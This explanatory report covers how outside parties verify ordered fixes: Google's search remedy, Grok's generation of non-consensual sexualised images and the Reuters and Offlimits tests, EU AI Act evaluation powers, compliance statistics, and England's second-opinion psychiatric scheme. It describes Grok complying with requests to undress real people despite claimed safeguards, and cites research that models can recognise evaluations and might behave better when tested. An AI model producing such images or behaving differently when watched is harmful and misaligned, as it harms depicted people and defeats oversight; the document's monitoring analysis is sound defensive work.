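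The committee is therefore working, but competitors are waiting partly for it to finish its preparations. MediaPost's *DOJ Fights Google's 'Premature' Request To Stay Antitrust Order* reported that the enforcers told the court sharing could not begin until the committee, the parties and the judge had settled the details. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, Mehta expressed concern that the preparations were dragging on, according to Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*. The remedy is due to last six years, and nearly one has passed since the final judgment. Mehta could extend it, as the judge in the Microsoft case did, but an extension would not help a competitor that had already run out of money.

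## Ordered changes to generative AI models: Grok and the EU AI Act

Google's technical committee can test the data-sharing arrangements before any competitor depends on them. Outside testers of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had only ordinary accounts and had to check its safeguards while people were already using the service to harm others.

In late December 2025, X, Musk's social network, began letting users alter any picture posted there by typing a request to Grok. Many asked it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Amsterdam District Court cited this estimate in a judgment that ordered the companies to stop (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026).

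### Four changes in three weeks

Fatimah reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) that by 3 January Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards". According to the court, four changes followed. Around 4 January xAI strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children. Around 9 January the companies limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account on X could no longer put real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis. The companies' lawyers later wrote that by 20 January similar limits applied worldwide, on Grok's website and in the chat function inside X as well.

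People can reach Grok through its account on X, the chat function, the website or a separate app, so a safeguard on one of these may not cover the others. Charging for access is a weaker safeguard, because it reduces the number of images but may not make it harder for a subscriber to create an image of somebody undressed.

Two days after X's announcement, The Guardian reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed, real women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis. The newspaper said it had also posted the result on X, where anyone with an account could watch it within seconds.

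Before the changes, the European research group AI Forensics found that 53 per cent of the Grok images it studied from the last week of December showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank's analysis from mid-January found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the content. These findings do not show that the changes made things worse, because the two groups used different samples and definitions, and neither counted how many requests Grok had refused.

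### Ninety-eight prompts from nine reporters

Reuters counted how often Grok refused. Nine of its reporters, in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented. The results appear in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

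Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, or 82 per cent. In 31 of those cases the reporter had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 the reporter had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 further prompts, or 67 per cent.

The two batches fall on either side of 20 January, the date xAI's lawyers later gave for the worldwide safeguards, so they serve as a rough before-and-after test of that change, though the reporters could not have planned it. Grok's compliance fell by 14 percentage points, but with so few prompts, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. The reporters would have needed about 80 prompts in each batch to have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 80 to 60 per cent. The second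 batch is still damaging for xAI, because Grok complied with two in three prompts, which is hard to reconcile with what its lawyers called "stringent technical safeguards".

Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, none of which produced images. This shows that refusing such requests was technically feasible. Reuters also found that the Grok account on X was no longer publishing sexualised images on the same scale, so the change of 14 January had apparently worked where it applied.

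The failures to produce an image are harder to interpret. Only seven of Grok's replies described the request as inappropriate. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different person. An error might be a safeguard or a temporary fault, and a tester without access to the company's logs cannot tell which.

X and xAI did not answer Reuters's detailed questions, including whether they had changed anything between the two batches. xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

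### What Brazil asked for and what it received

Several governments had already intervened. Malaysia restored access to Grok after safeguards were introduced, according to TRT World. Brazil's data protection agency, consumer bureau and federal prosecutors wanted more evidence. In January they recommended that X stop Grok from generating sexualised images of minors and of identifiable adults who had not consented, remove existing images, set up a complaints system and write a report on the data protection risks. X had until 27 January to confirm it had taken the first measures, according to CADE Project's *Brazilian authorities issue joint recommendation to X over Grok AI*.

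Tech Policy Press reported in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* that X's Brazilian subsidiary said it had no "technical or legal means to intervene" in how the platform worked. X also claimed to have deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. Those figures describe its response to past misuse and are little evidence of whether Grok would still produce such images. X's responses to the investigations were mainly its own declarations, with little supporting evidence (Santiago, 2026, *X filed mainly self-declarations with Brazilian authorities in Grok AI nude probes*). Checks showed that people could still make sexualised deepfakes with Grok. Citizen Digital reported in *Brazil orders X to 'immediately' block Grok sexualized deepfakes* that in February the Brazilian authorities criticised X's response as not transparent and ordered the company to fix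 the problem within five days or face fines and legal action.

### The Amsterdam order

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, thought regulators were moving too slowly and sued xAI and two X companies on 24 February. On 6 March the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted intimate images of real people without their consent, or child abuse images. When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said that its tests had succeeded anyway, and the lawyers asked for the account it had used, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Later that day Offlimits made new examples with Grok, including a video that placed a real person in a sexualised context. Grok generated the video from one photograph without checking whether the person had consented.

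Any monitor should record the five things on the lawyers' list, because a company can easily dismiss a failure that it cannot reproduce. But a company that receives the exact prompts can block them without fixing the underlying weakness. A monitor could guard against this by disclosing half of the successful prompts and keeping the rest for a retest. If the disclosed prompts stop working and the withheld ones still work, the repair is superficial.

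One video was enough to refute the claim that Grok could not fail, though it cannot show how often Grok fails. The court also noted that the companies argued both that Grok could no longer generate child abuse images and that nobody could technically guarantee 100 per cent compliance. It asked why the safeguards of 4 and 20 January apparently did not cover the separate app.

On 26 March, a month after the summons, the court banned xAI from generating or distributing sexual images of people living in the Netherlands who are "partially or wholly stripped naked without having given their explicit permission" (translation from Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images*, 2026). A second ban covers child abuse material in the Netherlands, and X may not offer Grok on its platform while the violations continue. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok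 to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls the order the first binding injunction by a European court against an AI image generator over such content.

Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for every day of non-compliance, up to €10 million, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026). A company that ignored the order would reach the maximum after 100 days and face no further penalty under it.

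The court did not appoint a monitor. According to Jahangir, the companies had ten working days to confirm in writing to Offlimits how they had complied. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) mentions no other form of reporting. Offlimits therefore has to read the companies' own account of the change and look for breaches itself. It is better equipped for this than most claimants because it has already shown that it can test Grok from outside.

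The wording of the ban makes it harder to test, because a photograph doesn't show whether a person has consented or where she lives. Offlimits (2026) argues that because Grok does not check where people live, xAI can comply only by withdrawing the function worldwide. xAI could also object that a volunteer who lends her picture for a test has consented, so a tester should aim to show that Grok never asks for consent, rather than that one volunteer was wronged. Testing for child abuse images is harder still, because making or possessing them is normally a crime, and a tester who got Grok to produce one could be committing an offence. It is safer to send the prompts to xAI's filters with image generation switched off and record which ones get through, but this requires xAI's cooperation.

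It is unclear whether Offlimits received a satisfactory confirmation or whether any penalty became due.

### Regulators without a result

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later, it concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It could therefore examine the social network where people shared the images, but not the company that made the model. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is running a parallel investigation of both companies, according to MLex's *X, X.AI face parallel UK probes over Grok*.

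In February Ofcom announced what it calls a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X, in which its own researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom manages. This is close to testing the live service as customers experience it. But Ofcom published the months of the audit in advance, so the company had a chance to make the service behave better than usual during that period.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, gives no failure rate for Grok. The investigation remains open and now concentrates on illegal content. Ofcom found that some X accounts without proof of age could access pornography meant to be restricted to adults. X changed its system immediately, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making a finding. The update describes the change but doesn't mention any later test of it.

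Ofcom got more measurable promises from X in May, about illegal hate and terrorist posts. X accepted numerical targets for handling reports of such posts and agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year. The data still come from X, but Ofcom can compare them with the targets.

The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, criticised the risk reports that X must write about its service. None of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Facebook's privacy assessments had a similar weakness, because the company had chosen which controls the assessor would test. Outside researchers could not easily fill the gap because,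 according to Marsh in *Sexualized images on X*, X blocked their work on sexualised images.

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has also imposed a general ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A week before the ban took effect, members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to the newspaper's *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

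### Articles 92 and 93

The AI Act also lets the Commission examine general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and are often built into other companies' products. These powers became enforceable in August 2026, and they are closer than those in the Digital Services Act to a procedure for ordering a change to a model and checking the change.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to find out whether its provider is meeting the Act's obligations, if the documents the Commission has already requested are not enough to tell. It may also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

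The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. They must have relevant expertise and be independent of any AI provider, a stricter rule than the one that let Meta propose its own reviewer. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface, which lets the evaluators send the model thousands of prompts automatically, or through other technical means, including the source code. It must give reasons for its request and set a deadline. Before asking for access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

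Article 93 then allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its obligations under the Act, reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recall is straightforward for a model that runs only on the provider's servers. If the provider has published the model for anyone to download, a recall does not remove existing copies.

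The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The company would then have helped write the change it must make, much like in a consent decree, except that no judge would be involved.

Article 93 does not require anyone to test the model again after the provider has acted, which leaves a gap for anyone who wants to verify such a change. The AI Office has a general power to monitor compliance and could probably order a second evaluation, but a commitment would be safer if it named the test, the dates and the tester.

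Article 92 gives access to the model, but Grok's failures depended on the whole product: the editing button on X, the filters around the model and the rules about who could use it. An evaluator who reached the model through a programming interface might bypass the filters and report failures that ordinary users would never see, and might also miss a fault in the app.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used either article against any company. The investigation it has announced into Grok relies on the Digital Services Act.

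### Testing a limit of one in a hundred

Suppose Grok's provider commits that Grok will produce an image in response to no more than 1 per cent of requests to undress a real person, and the Commission makes that commitment binding. A monitor sends 300 such requests and gets no images. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of getting no images would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent. This is just below the 5 per cent risk of error that statisticians conventionally accept, so the result narrowly supports the claim that Grok meets the limit.

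If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. A monitor that ran 55 trials, as many as in the first Reuters batch, and saw no failures could conclude only that the rate was below about 5.5 per cent.

A monitor who sees five failures in 1,000 trials has measured a rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, but the result does not quite support compliance. A model with a true rate of 1 per cent would produce five failures or fewer about 6.6 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule that rate out. The upper bound on the true rate is about 1.05 per cent, just above the limit. The table gives the possible outcomes of 1,000 trials.

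| Failures in 1,000 independent trials | What the monitor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The failure rate is below 1 per cent |
| 5 to 15 | Nothing about which side of the limit it is on |
| 16 or more | The failure rate is above 1 per cent |

An order should specify whether the company must prove compliance or the regulator must prove a breach, because that decides who loses if the result is in the middle row. With ten failures, the company would lose in the first case and win in the second. Meta's settlement over teenage users partly favours the company, since it presumes compliance in some circumstances.

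Small tests can also fail a company whose model complies with the order. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent, less than a third of what the order allows, would still produce at least one failure in 300 trials about 59 per cent of the time. If the monitor ran 1,000 trials and allowed four failures, the same model would pass about 82 per cent of the time. A company confident in its safeguards should therefore prefer the longer test.

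Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a monitor tests a compliant model every month, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a breach. Over twelve months, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. If the monitor tested Grok's four routes separately each month, the 48 tests would raise that chance to 91 per cent.

The monitor can reduce false reports by running a second, independent test after an alarm and reporting a breach only if both tests indicate one. This lowers the yearly chance of a false report on a single route from 46 to about 3 per cent. The second test will miss some real breaches, so the order could require the company to investigate after the first alarm and reserve penalties for confirmed breaches.

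### Which prompts and who judges them

All of this arithmetic assumes independent trials, and prompts are often alike. Suppose the monitor writes 30 prompts and sends each of them ten times. If Grok refuses a prompt once, it will probably refuse it again, so the ten repetitions provide much less information than ten different prompts. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by:

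1 + (repetitions − 1) × correlation

With ten repetitions and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The 300 trials then provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones, and a result with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 5.5 per cent. The monitor would do better to collect 300 different requests, written by different people and using different photographs.

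The mix of requests in a test can also decide the result. Grok might, for example, fail on 0.1 per cent of crude requests ("take her clothes off") and 8 per cent of indirect ones, such as those describing a medical examination or a film scene. Its overall failure rate would be 0.9 per cent in a test with nine crude requests for every indirect one, and 4 per cent in a test with equal numbers of each. With any limit between those rates, Grok would pass the first test and fail the second. A tester could honestly choose either mix, since the first may resemble what most users type and the second better represents people determined to get around the filters. A regulator could set a separate limit for each kind of request, because an average can hide a high failure rate on the indirect ones.

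Someone also has to decide which images count as failures. Reuters's reporters could look at 98 results themselves, but a monitor with thousands will probably use software. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini to judge whether the people in Grok's images appeared to be 18 or younger. If the software overlooks one forbidden image in ten, 300 apparently clean results support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1.1 per cent, and the model narrowly misses the standard it seemed to meet. Human reviewers should check a random sample of the images the software has passed to estimate how many forbidden ones it misses.

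Even if only 1 per cent of requests to undress somebody truly succeed, that may be too many. If people made 100,000 such requests a day, a compliant Grok could still produce 1,000 images a day. The effect review should therefore measure the number of images that reach the public as well as the percentage of requests that succeed.

### Refusals, updates and disguised tests

The easiest way to make a model safer is to make it refuse more requests. X could satisfy the Amsterdam order by removing image editing altogether, and the judge would have no reason to object. But if a regulator wants to preserve legitimate uses, the monitor also has to test requests that Grok should accept, such as a retailer asking for a picture of a swimming costume on an invented person. Suppose that a new filter cuts forbidden images from 400 to 4 in 1,000 attempts, but also cuts successful legitimate requests from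 950 to 700 in 1,000. The filter has achieved its purpose, but a monitor who sent only forbidden requests would not discover that many legitimate ones now fail. To measure both effects, the monitor needs results for both sets of requests from before the change.

A test result also becomes outdated when the safeguards change. xAI and X altered Grok's safeguards four times in three weeks, and a monthly test would have missed most of those versions. Running the full test after every update would be expensive, but a monitor notified of each update could run a fixed set of a few hundred prompts and save the full test for major changes.

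The monitor then has to confirm that the version it tested is the one people use. For RealPage's pricing models, comparing a file's hash with the hash of the one in live use largely confirms this. A chatbot consists of files, filters and instructions spread over many servers, so a matching hash for the model would not show that the same filter was running in the app. The company could record a hash of the entire configuration after every change and attach it to each logged reply. The monitor could check those logs by sending requests from undisclosed accounts and later finding the replies in the logs. It could also send the same 500 prompts to the company's test copy and to the live service. If one refuses 490 and the other 430, they are probably different systems.

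Matching versions is not enough if the model behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can acquire a similar ability from its training without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that the best model examined, given one test conversation and one real one, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This shows that the model had the information it would need to behave better in tests, but not that it did so.

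A monitor can check whether a model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use by sending the same request in two forms. One is a tidy prompt like those in published safety tests, and the other has the spelling mistakes, chatter and earlier messages of a genuine conversation. If the model fails on 2 of 1,000 tidy prompts and 19 of 1,000 messy ones, the official test has been underestimating the problem. The cause might be test recognition or filters that handle untidy language badly. The distinction hardly matters for compliance, because users write untidily and the second figure is closer to what they experience.

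### Who could do this work

Few organisations have the skill and access to run such tests, and none of the recent schemes for auditing AI developers was designed to verify a specific ordered change.

Illinois adopted an audit law in 2026 for developers of the most advanced models. The law could help create a profession of qualified auditors, but an auditor who reviews a developer's general safety practices would still need a separate mandate and a separate set of prompts to establish whether a company had fixed a particular fault.

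xAI is among the six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A court could appoint an auditor who already works under the accord, though it would first have to ask who chose the auditor and who might hire them again.

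In the same month, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). These evaluators could learn about updates as they happened and confirm which version was in service. Nobody testing Grok from outside could do either. But the evaluators' presence depends on the company's promise, and they would need authority from a court or regulator to report a breach of an order over the company's objections.

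## Second-opinion doctors for compulsory psychiatric treatment

In England and Wales, when a detained patient refuses certain treatments or cannot consent to them, a psychiatrist from outside the treating team must decide whether the treatment should go ahead. This psychiatrist is called a second opinion appointed doctor (SOAD). Such merits review is almost entirely absent from the AI cases, where monitors mostly check whether a company has made a change that somebody else has already decided on.

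Before 1983, it was uncertain whether hospitals could lawfully treat detained patients without their consent. A 1978 government white paper proposed settling the question and requiring a second opinion for some treatments. The government at first favoured panels drawn from several professions, but many doctors objected, and Parliament gave the job to a single doctor. The Court of Appeal recounts this history in *Wooder, R (on the application of) v Feggetter & Anor* (2002). A panel would have been slower, but its members from other professions might have questioned assumptions that two psychiatrists share.

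### Which treatments need a certificate

Under the *Mental Health Act 1983*, a hospital can give a detained patient most treatments for mental disorder without consent or a second opinion. The main exceptions are neurosurgery that destroys brain tissue, medication that continues for more than three months, and electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which passes a current through the brain to cause a brief seizure. The table shows the non-emergency rules for adults.

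| Treatment | Patient consents | Patient cannot decide | Patient can decide and refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery | Allowed with a SOAD's certificate | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| ECT | Allowed | Allowed with a SOAD's certificate | Not allowed |
| Medication, first three months | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Medication after three months | Allowed | Allowed with a SOAD's certificate | Allowed with a SOAD's certificate |

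*Assessment and certification of neurosurgery for mental disorder* explains that two lay people join the second opinion appointed doctor to confirm that a patient's consent to neurosurgery is valid. It also notes that the Mental Welfare Commission provided similar certification in Scotland under a 1984 law.

The three months run from the first dose of any medicine for mental disorder during the detention. The treating psychiatrist can use this time to find out what works, but a patient may receive forced injections for weeks before any outsider has to consider whether they are a good idea.

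A hospital need not wait for a SOAD if treatment is immediately necessary to save the patient's life. It can also act at once to prevent a serious deterioration, as long as the treatment is not irreversible. It can do the same to relieve serious suffering or stop the patient from being violent or dangerous, as long as the treatment is neither irreversible nor hazardous.

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health and care regulator, appoints the SOADs in England and runs and funds the scheme. The treating psychiatrist requests a second opinion but does not choose who gives it. Meta, by contrast, proposed and paid its own reviewer for the housing ads.

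The second opinion appointed doctor (SOAD) must see the patient in private and consult the treating psychiatrist, a nurse who has cared for the patient, and another professional who is neither a nurse nor a doctor, such as a psychologist. The SOAD may then approve all, part or none of the treatment plan. There is no appeal against a refusal, according to *Lessons from export to New Zealand of the second opinion appointed doctor* (Dawson, Glue and colleagues, 2014).

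### John Wooder's certificate

John Wooder killed a man in a London shop in 1985 and was still in a secure hospital 15 years later. He believed that, before he left the US Army, someone had hypnotised him and planted codes in his mind. He complained that his antipsychotic drugs had very unpleasant side effects, and he had withdrawn his consent to them in the past.

In October 2000, the certificate that allowed the hospital to medicate Wooder expired. He went 17 days without the drugs while the hospital sought a new certificate. His solicitors wrote to the Mental Health Act Commission, which then ran the scheme, asking the SOAD to recommend a longer break. He wanted to find out how he would be without medication, and to have doctors investigate the dizziness and other symptoms he blamed on a head injury.

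The second-opinion doctor, Craig Feggetter, read the solicitors' letter and a 25-page document from the treating psychiatrist. On 25 October he interviewed Wooder, consulted the staff and signed a certificate. The hospital restarted the medication the next day.

Feggetter had accepted that the side effects were a problem, but he thought that the hospital could manage them and that they did not outweigh the benefits. He was mainly worried that Wooder might become violent without treatment. Wooder's lawyers replied that there was no evidence he had deteriorated during the 17 days off the drugs, and that the killing was his only recorded act of violence. A relapse can take much longer than 17 days, so the break could not settle the matter, but it was the only recent evidence of what he was like without treatment.

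When the solicitors asked for Feggetter's reasons, the Commission replied on his behalf. It first wrote that he had accepted the staff's view that Wooder lacked the capacity to decide about his treatment. Four days later it wrote again to correct this, saying Feggetter thought that Wooder was capable of consenting but was refusing. The error was serious because overriding a capable person's refusal needs a stronger justification than deciding for someone who cannot decide.

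The Court of Appeal ruled in April 2002 that a SOAD who overrides a capable patient's refusal must give written reasons. The Commission had not wanted to expose doctors to legal arguments about their wording. The judges said that a SOAD need only explain the substantive points clearly, and that a two-page letter Feggetter had already written to the Commission would have been enough. They also cited an Australian review which found that decisions had improved in the ten years after officials there came under a similar duty.

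The treating psychiatrist passes the reasons to the patient, but may withhold them if they would probably cause serious harm to the patient or someone else. A patient who reads the reasons after an injection can use them only to contest the next one. The judges disagreed about timing, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Guidance on answering the pop quizzes*. Lord Justice Sedley thought patients should receive the reasons in time to respond to them, while Lord Justice Brooke thought it might not always be right to delay treatment.

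### A reasonable plan or the right one

Six months before the ruling on reasons, the same court had considered how independently a SOAD must judge. In *Detained patients and the right to refuse treatment*, Bowen describes the case of a man known as Mr W, whom he represented as a barrister. Mr W had been in Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, for more than 30 years when a new psychiatrist took over his care in 1999 and decided to try antipsychotic drugs. Mr W objected strongly. Several psychiatrists, including an earlier SOAD, had thought the drugs unjustified, and another warned that forced injections could kill him because of a heart condition.

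A new SOAD agreed that the trial was "within the bounds of acceptable medical practice". Staff injected Mr W by force that day and again two weeks later, before his lawyers obtained an emergency injunction.

The SOAD had used the test in the Commission's official guidance, which advised approving any reasonable plan, even one the SOAD would not have chosen. In the resulting judgment, *Wilkinson*, the court called this approach too deferential. Suppose psychiatrists commonly prescribe a drug at either a high or a low dose, and a SOAD believes the low dose would help a patient just as much, with fewer side effects. Under the old guidance, the SOAD could approve the high dose, but after *Wilkinson* the SOAD had to decide whether the patient should have it.

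The Court of Appeal broadened the test further in *B, R (on the application of) v SS (Responsible Medical Officer)* (2006). A SOAD must be satisfied that the treatment is in the patient's best interests, taking into account less invasive alternatives and the distress of forced treatment. The court required "a truly independent assessment" and thought it insufficient for a SOAD to find that the plan was not manifestly unsound.

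*Wilkinson* also changed the role of judges. In most challenges to a public body's decision, an English court asks only whether the decision was lawful and reasonable. According to CASCAIDr's summary, *RMO Broadmoor Hospital and Mental Health Act Commission Second Opinion Doctor* (2017), the court here had to settle the medical dispute itself, including whether Mr W was capable of refusing treatment. The court ordered the doctors to attend for cross-examination.

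Few patients will get such a hearing. The judges in *Wilkinson* expected challenges to be rare, and in 2006 the court discouraged calling doctors to court if the SOAD had done the job properly. A mental health tribunal can consider whether a patient should be in hospital, but not whether a particular treatment is right. For most patients, then, the SOAD is the only independent person who decides on the merits of their treatment.

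### How often SOADs change the plan

The earliest evaluations suggested that SOADs seldom disagreed with the treating psychiatrist. In one of the first, *Second Opinions for ECT and Extended Medication*, West, an appointed doctor, analysed 200 of his own visits. Phil Fennell, a legal scholar, gave a more independent account in his book *Treatment Without Consent*. It found that SOADs rarely challenged the treating psychiatrist's decision, according to *Tracing the lines of assent*, a review in Times Higher Education. Dawson and colleagues cite another of Fennell's findings, that 60 per cent of approvals for ECT came within a week of the patient's detention and 18 per cent on the first day. A SOAD who visits that early has little evidence of how the patient is responding to other care.

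The official figures below come from Bowen for 1997–99, Dawson and colleagues for the next two periods, the law firm Mills & Reeve for 2023/24, and CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25* for the latest year.

| Period | Treatment | Plan unchanged | Slightly changed | Significantly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–99 | Medication | 85.3% | 12.8% | 1.9% |
| 1997–99 | ECT | 92.9% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
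| 2002–07 | Medication | 81% | – | – |
| 2011–12 | Medication | 68% | – | – |
| 2023/24 | All | 77% | – | – |
| 2024/25 | All | 79% | 17% | 3% |

In 2024/25 SOADs issued no certificate in a further 2 per cent of cases. The regulator did not previously publish this figure, and Dawson and colleagues found that its form had no space for a SOAD to decline. Of 10,851 decisions, about 1,850 involved slight changes, 330 involved significant changes and 220 ended without a certificate.

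The two most recent rows combine medication with ECT, which SOADs approve more readily, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier rows. But that probably does not explain the whole rise since 2012. If SOADs still left 68 per cent of medication plans and 93 per cent of ECT plans unchanged, ECT would have to account for 44 per cent of decisions to produce an average of 79 per cent. It probably accounts for far less, so SOADs now seem to approve a larger share of medication plans unchanged than they did in 2011–12.

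### Deference or better plans

A low rate of change could mean that SOADs defer to their colleagues, or that psychiatrists write better plans because they know a SOAD will read them. For example, a psychiatrist who expects questions about an unusually high dose may lower it before sending the request. The SOAD then approves the plan unchanged, and the statistics don't record the improvement.

The rate alone cannot separate these explanations. Suppose 20 of 100 plans need changing and the SOADs change all 20. Now suppose 50 need changing and the SOADs, reluctant to contradict their colleagues, change only 20. In both cases, 80 per cent of plans pass unchanged, but in the second, 30 patients receive treatment that a more independent doctor would have altered.

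The *Wilkinson* ruling provides a rough test. If SOADs had been approving plans they would not have chosen themselves, its stricter standard should have led them to make more changes. Unchanged approvals of medication fell from 85 per cent before the ruling to 81 per cent in 2002–07 and 68 per cent in 2011–12. This fits the view that some earlier approvals were deferential, as official guidance had recommended. However, most of the fall came after 2007, at least five years after the ruling. By then Parliament had amended the Act and a different regulator had taken over the scheme, so the ruling may not have been the main cause.

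Dawson and colleagues think that a high but incomplete rate of agreement is about right. Complete agreement would suggest rubber-stamping, while frequent disagreement would cast doubt on one of the doctors or on psychiatry itself. This test is a sensible way to rule out the extremes, but SOADs who altered a fifth of the plans at random would also pass it.

Their comparison with New Zealand is more informative. New Zealand copied the scheme in 1992 without a national body to run it. In some districts the treating psychiatrist chooses which colleague to ask, and the written opinions that Dawson and colleagues examined ranged from a single word to a three-page report. Approval rates were high in both countries. If independent appointment made SOADs much tougher, the English ones should have approved noticeably fewer plans. The comparison covered only three New Zealand centres and relied on their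 paperwork, so it cannot rule out a smaller effect.

New Zealand's law requires approval from "a" second psychiatrist, which makes it possible to ask another one after a refusal. Dawson and colleagues followed 11 patients whose treatment a SOAD had not fully approved, and in two cases someone sought a further opinion. A treating psychiatrist who can keep asking will probably get approval eventually. The English rule against appeals prevents this, but it leaves the final decision to a doctor who may know less about the patient and will not be responsible for the consequences.

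The regulator has some evidence of what SOADs miss. Hospitals must later report on treatment that a SOAD has certified, and a panel of clinicians reads the reports. In 2024/25, about one in five of the 3,758 reports required follow-up. The panel asked, for example, whether patients on high doses of antipsychotics were getting the necessary physical checks, and why courses of drugs for agitation had gone on so long. Some of these problems may have arisen after the SOAD's visit, so the figure doesn't measure how often SOADs make mistakes.

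A better test of deference would be to send two SOADs to the same patient without telling either what the other had decided. This would resemble the repeat measurements that kept pollution auditors honest in Gujarat. If the two often disagreed, a patient's treatment would depend heavily on which doctor came. If both approved the same plan, they might still both be deferring to the treating psychiatrist. To check for this, a few files could leave out the psychiatrist's recommendation until the SOAD had proposed a treatment.

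### Waiting for the second opinion

The regulator received 15,999 requests in 2024/25, the most since 2019/20. Hospitals cancelled 4,351 of them. The most common recorded reason, in 1,629 cases, was that the patient had already left hospital. CQC acknowledges that some of these patients may have received treatment without consent for their entire stay without ever seeing a SOAD.

Black or Black British patients in hospital waited an average of 21 days for the assessment, compared with 16 days for White British patients. For people on a community treatment order, who live outside hospital under conditions, the average wait rose by nine days to 94. In this group, Black patients waited 30 days longer than White British patients. CQC does not yet know what causes the difference. It removes patients' names and ethnicity from requests before SOADs accept them.

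Most of these patients could not have argued with the SOAD as Wooder did. Hospitals recorded 86 per cent of them as lacking the capacity to consent. Only 405 requests concerned detained patients who were capable of deciding about their medication and refused it.

A woman whom CQC calls Emily said that in her first weeks in hospital, staff often restrained her to give her medication she refused, and otherwise mostly left her alone. For the first month, nobody explained which drugs she would get or what would happen to her. Under the three-month rule, the hospital would not normally have needed a second opinion at that stage. Medication featured in 27 per cent of the 2,552 complaints that CQC received about the use of the Act that year.

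### What the 2025 Act changes

The *Mental Health Act 2025* requires a second opinion earlier and gives more weight to a capable patient's refusal. If a patient cannot decide, the hospital will need a certificate after two months of medication instead of three. If a patient can decide and refuses, it will need one before the first dose, except in an emergency. The same applies if the medication would conflict with a valid decision the patient made before losing capacity.

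The hospital must also have a "compelling reason" to override the refusal. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) presents this as a condition that a SOAD must certify, but the Act defines it less strictly than the phrase suggests. A reason is compelling if no appropriate alternative is available, or if the patient has refused all of them. A patient can therefore prevent an injection by accepting suitable tablets instead.

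The treating psychiatrist will have to evaluate alternatives, help the patient take part in the decision and consider the patient's wishes and values. The SOAD will have to certify that the psychiatrist has done this and that the treatment is appropriate. SOADs already review the merits of the decision, so the new requirement adds a check on how the psychiatrist reached it. This could improve plans before they reach the SOAD, but could also lead to longer forms without better treatment.

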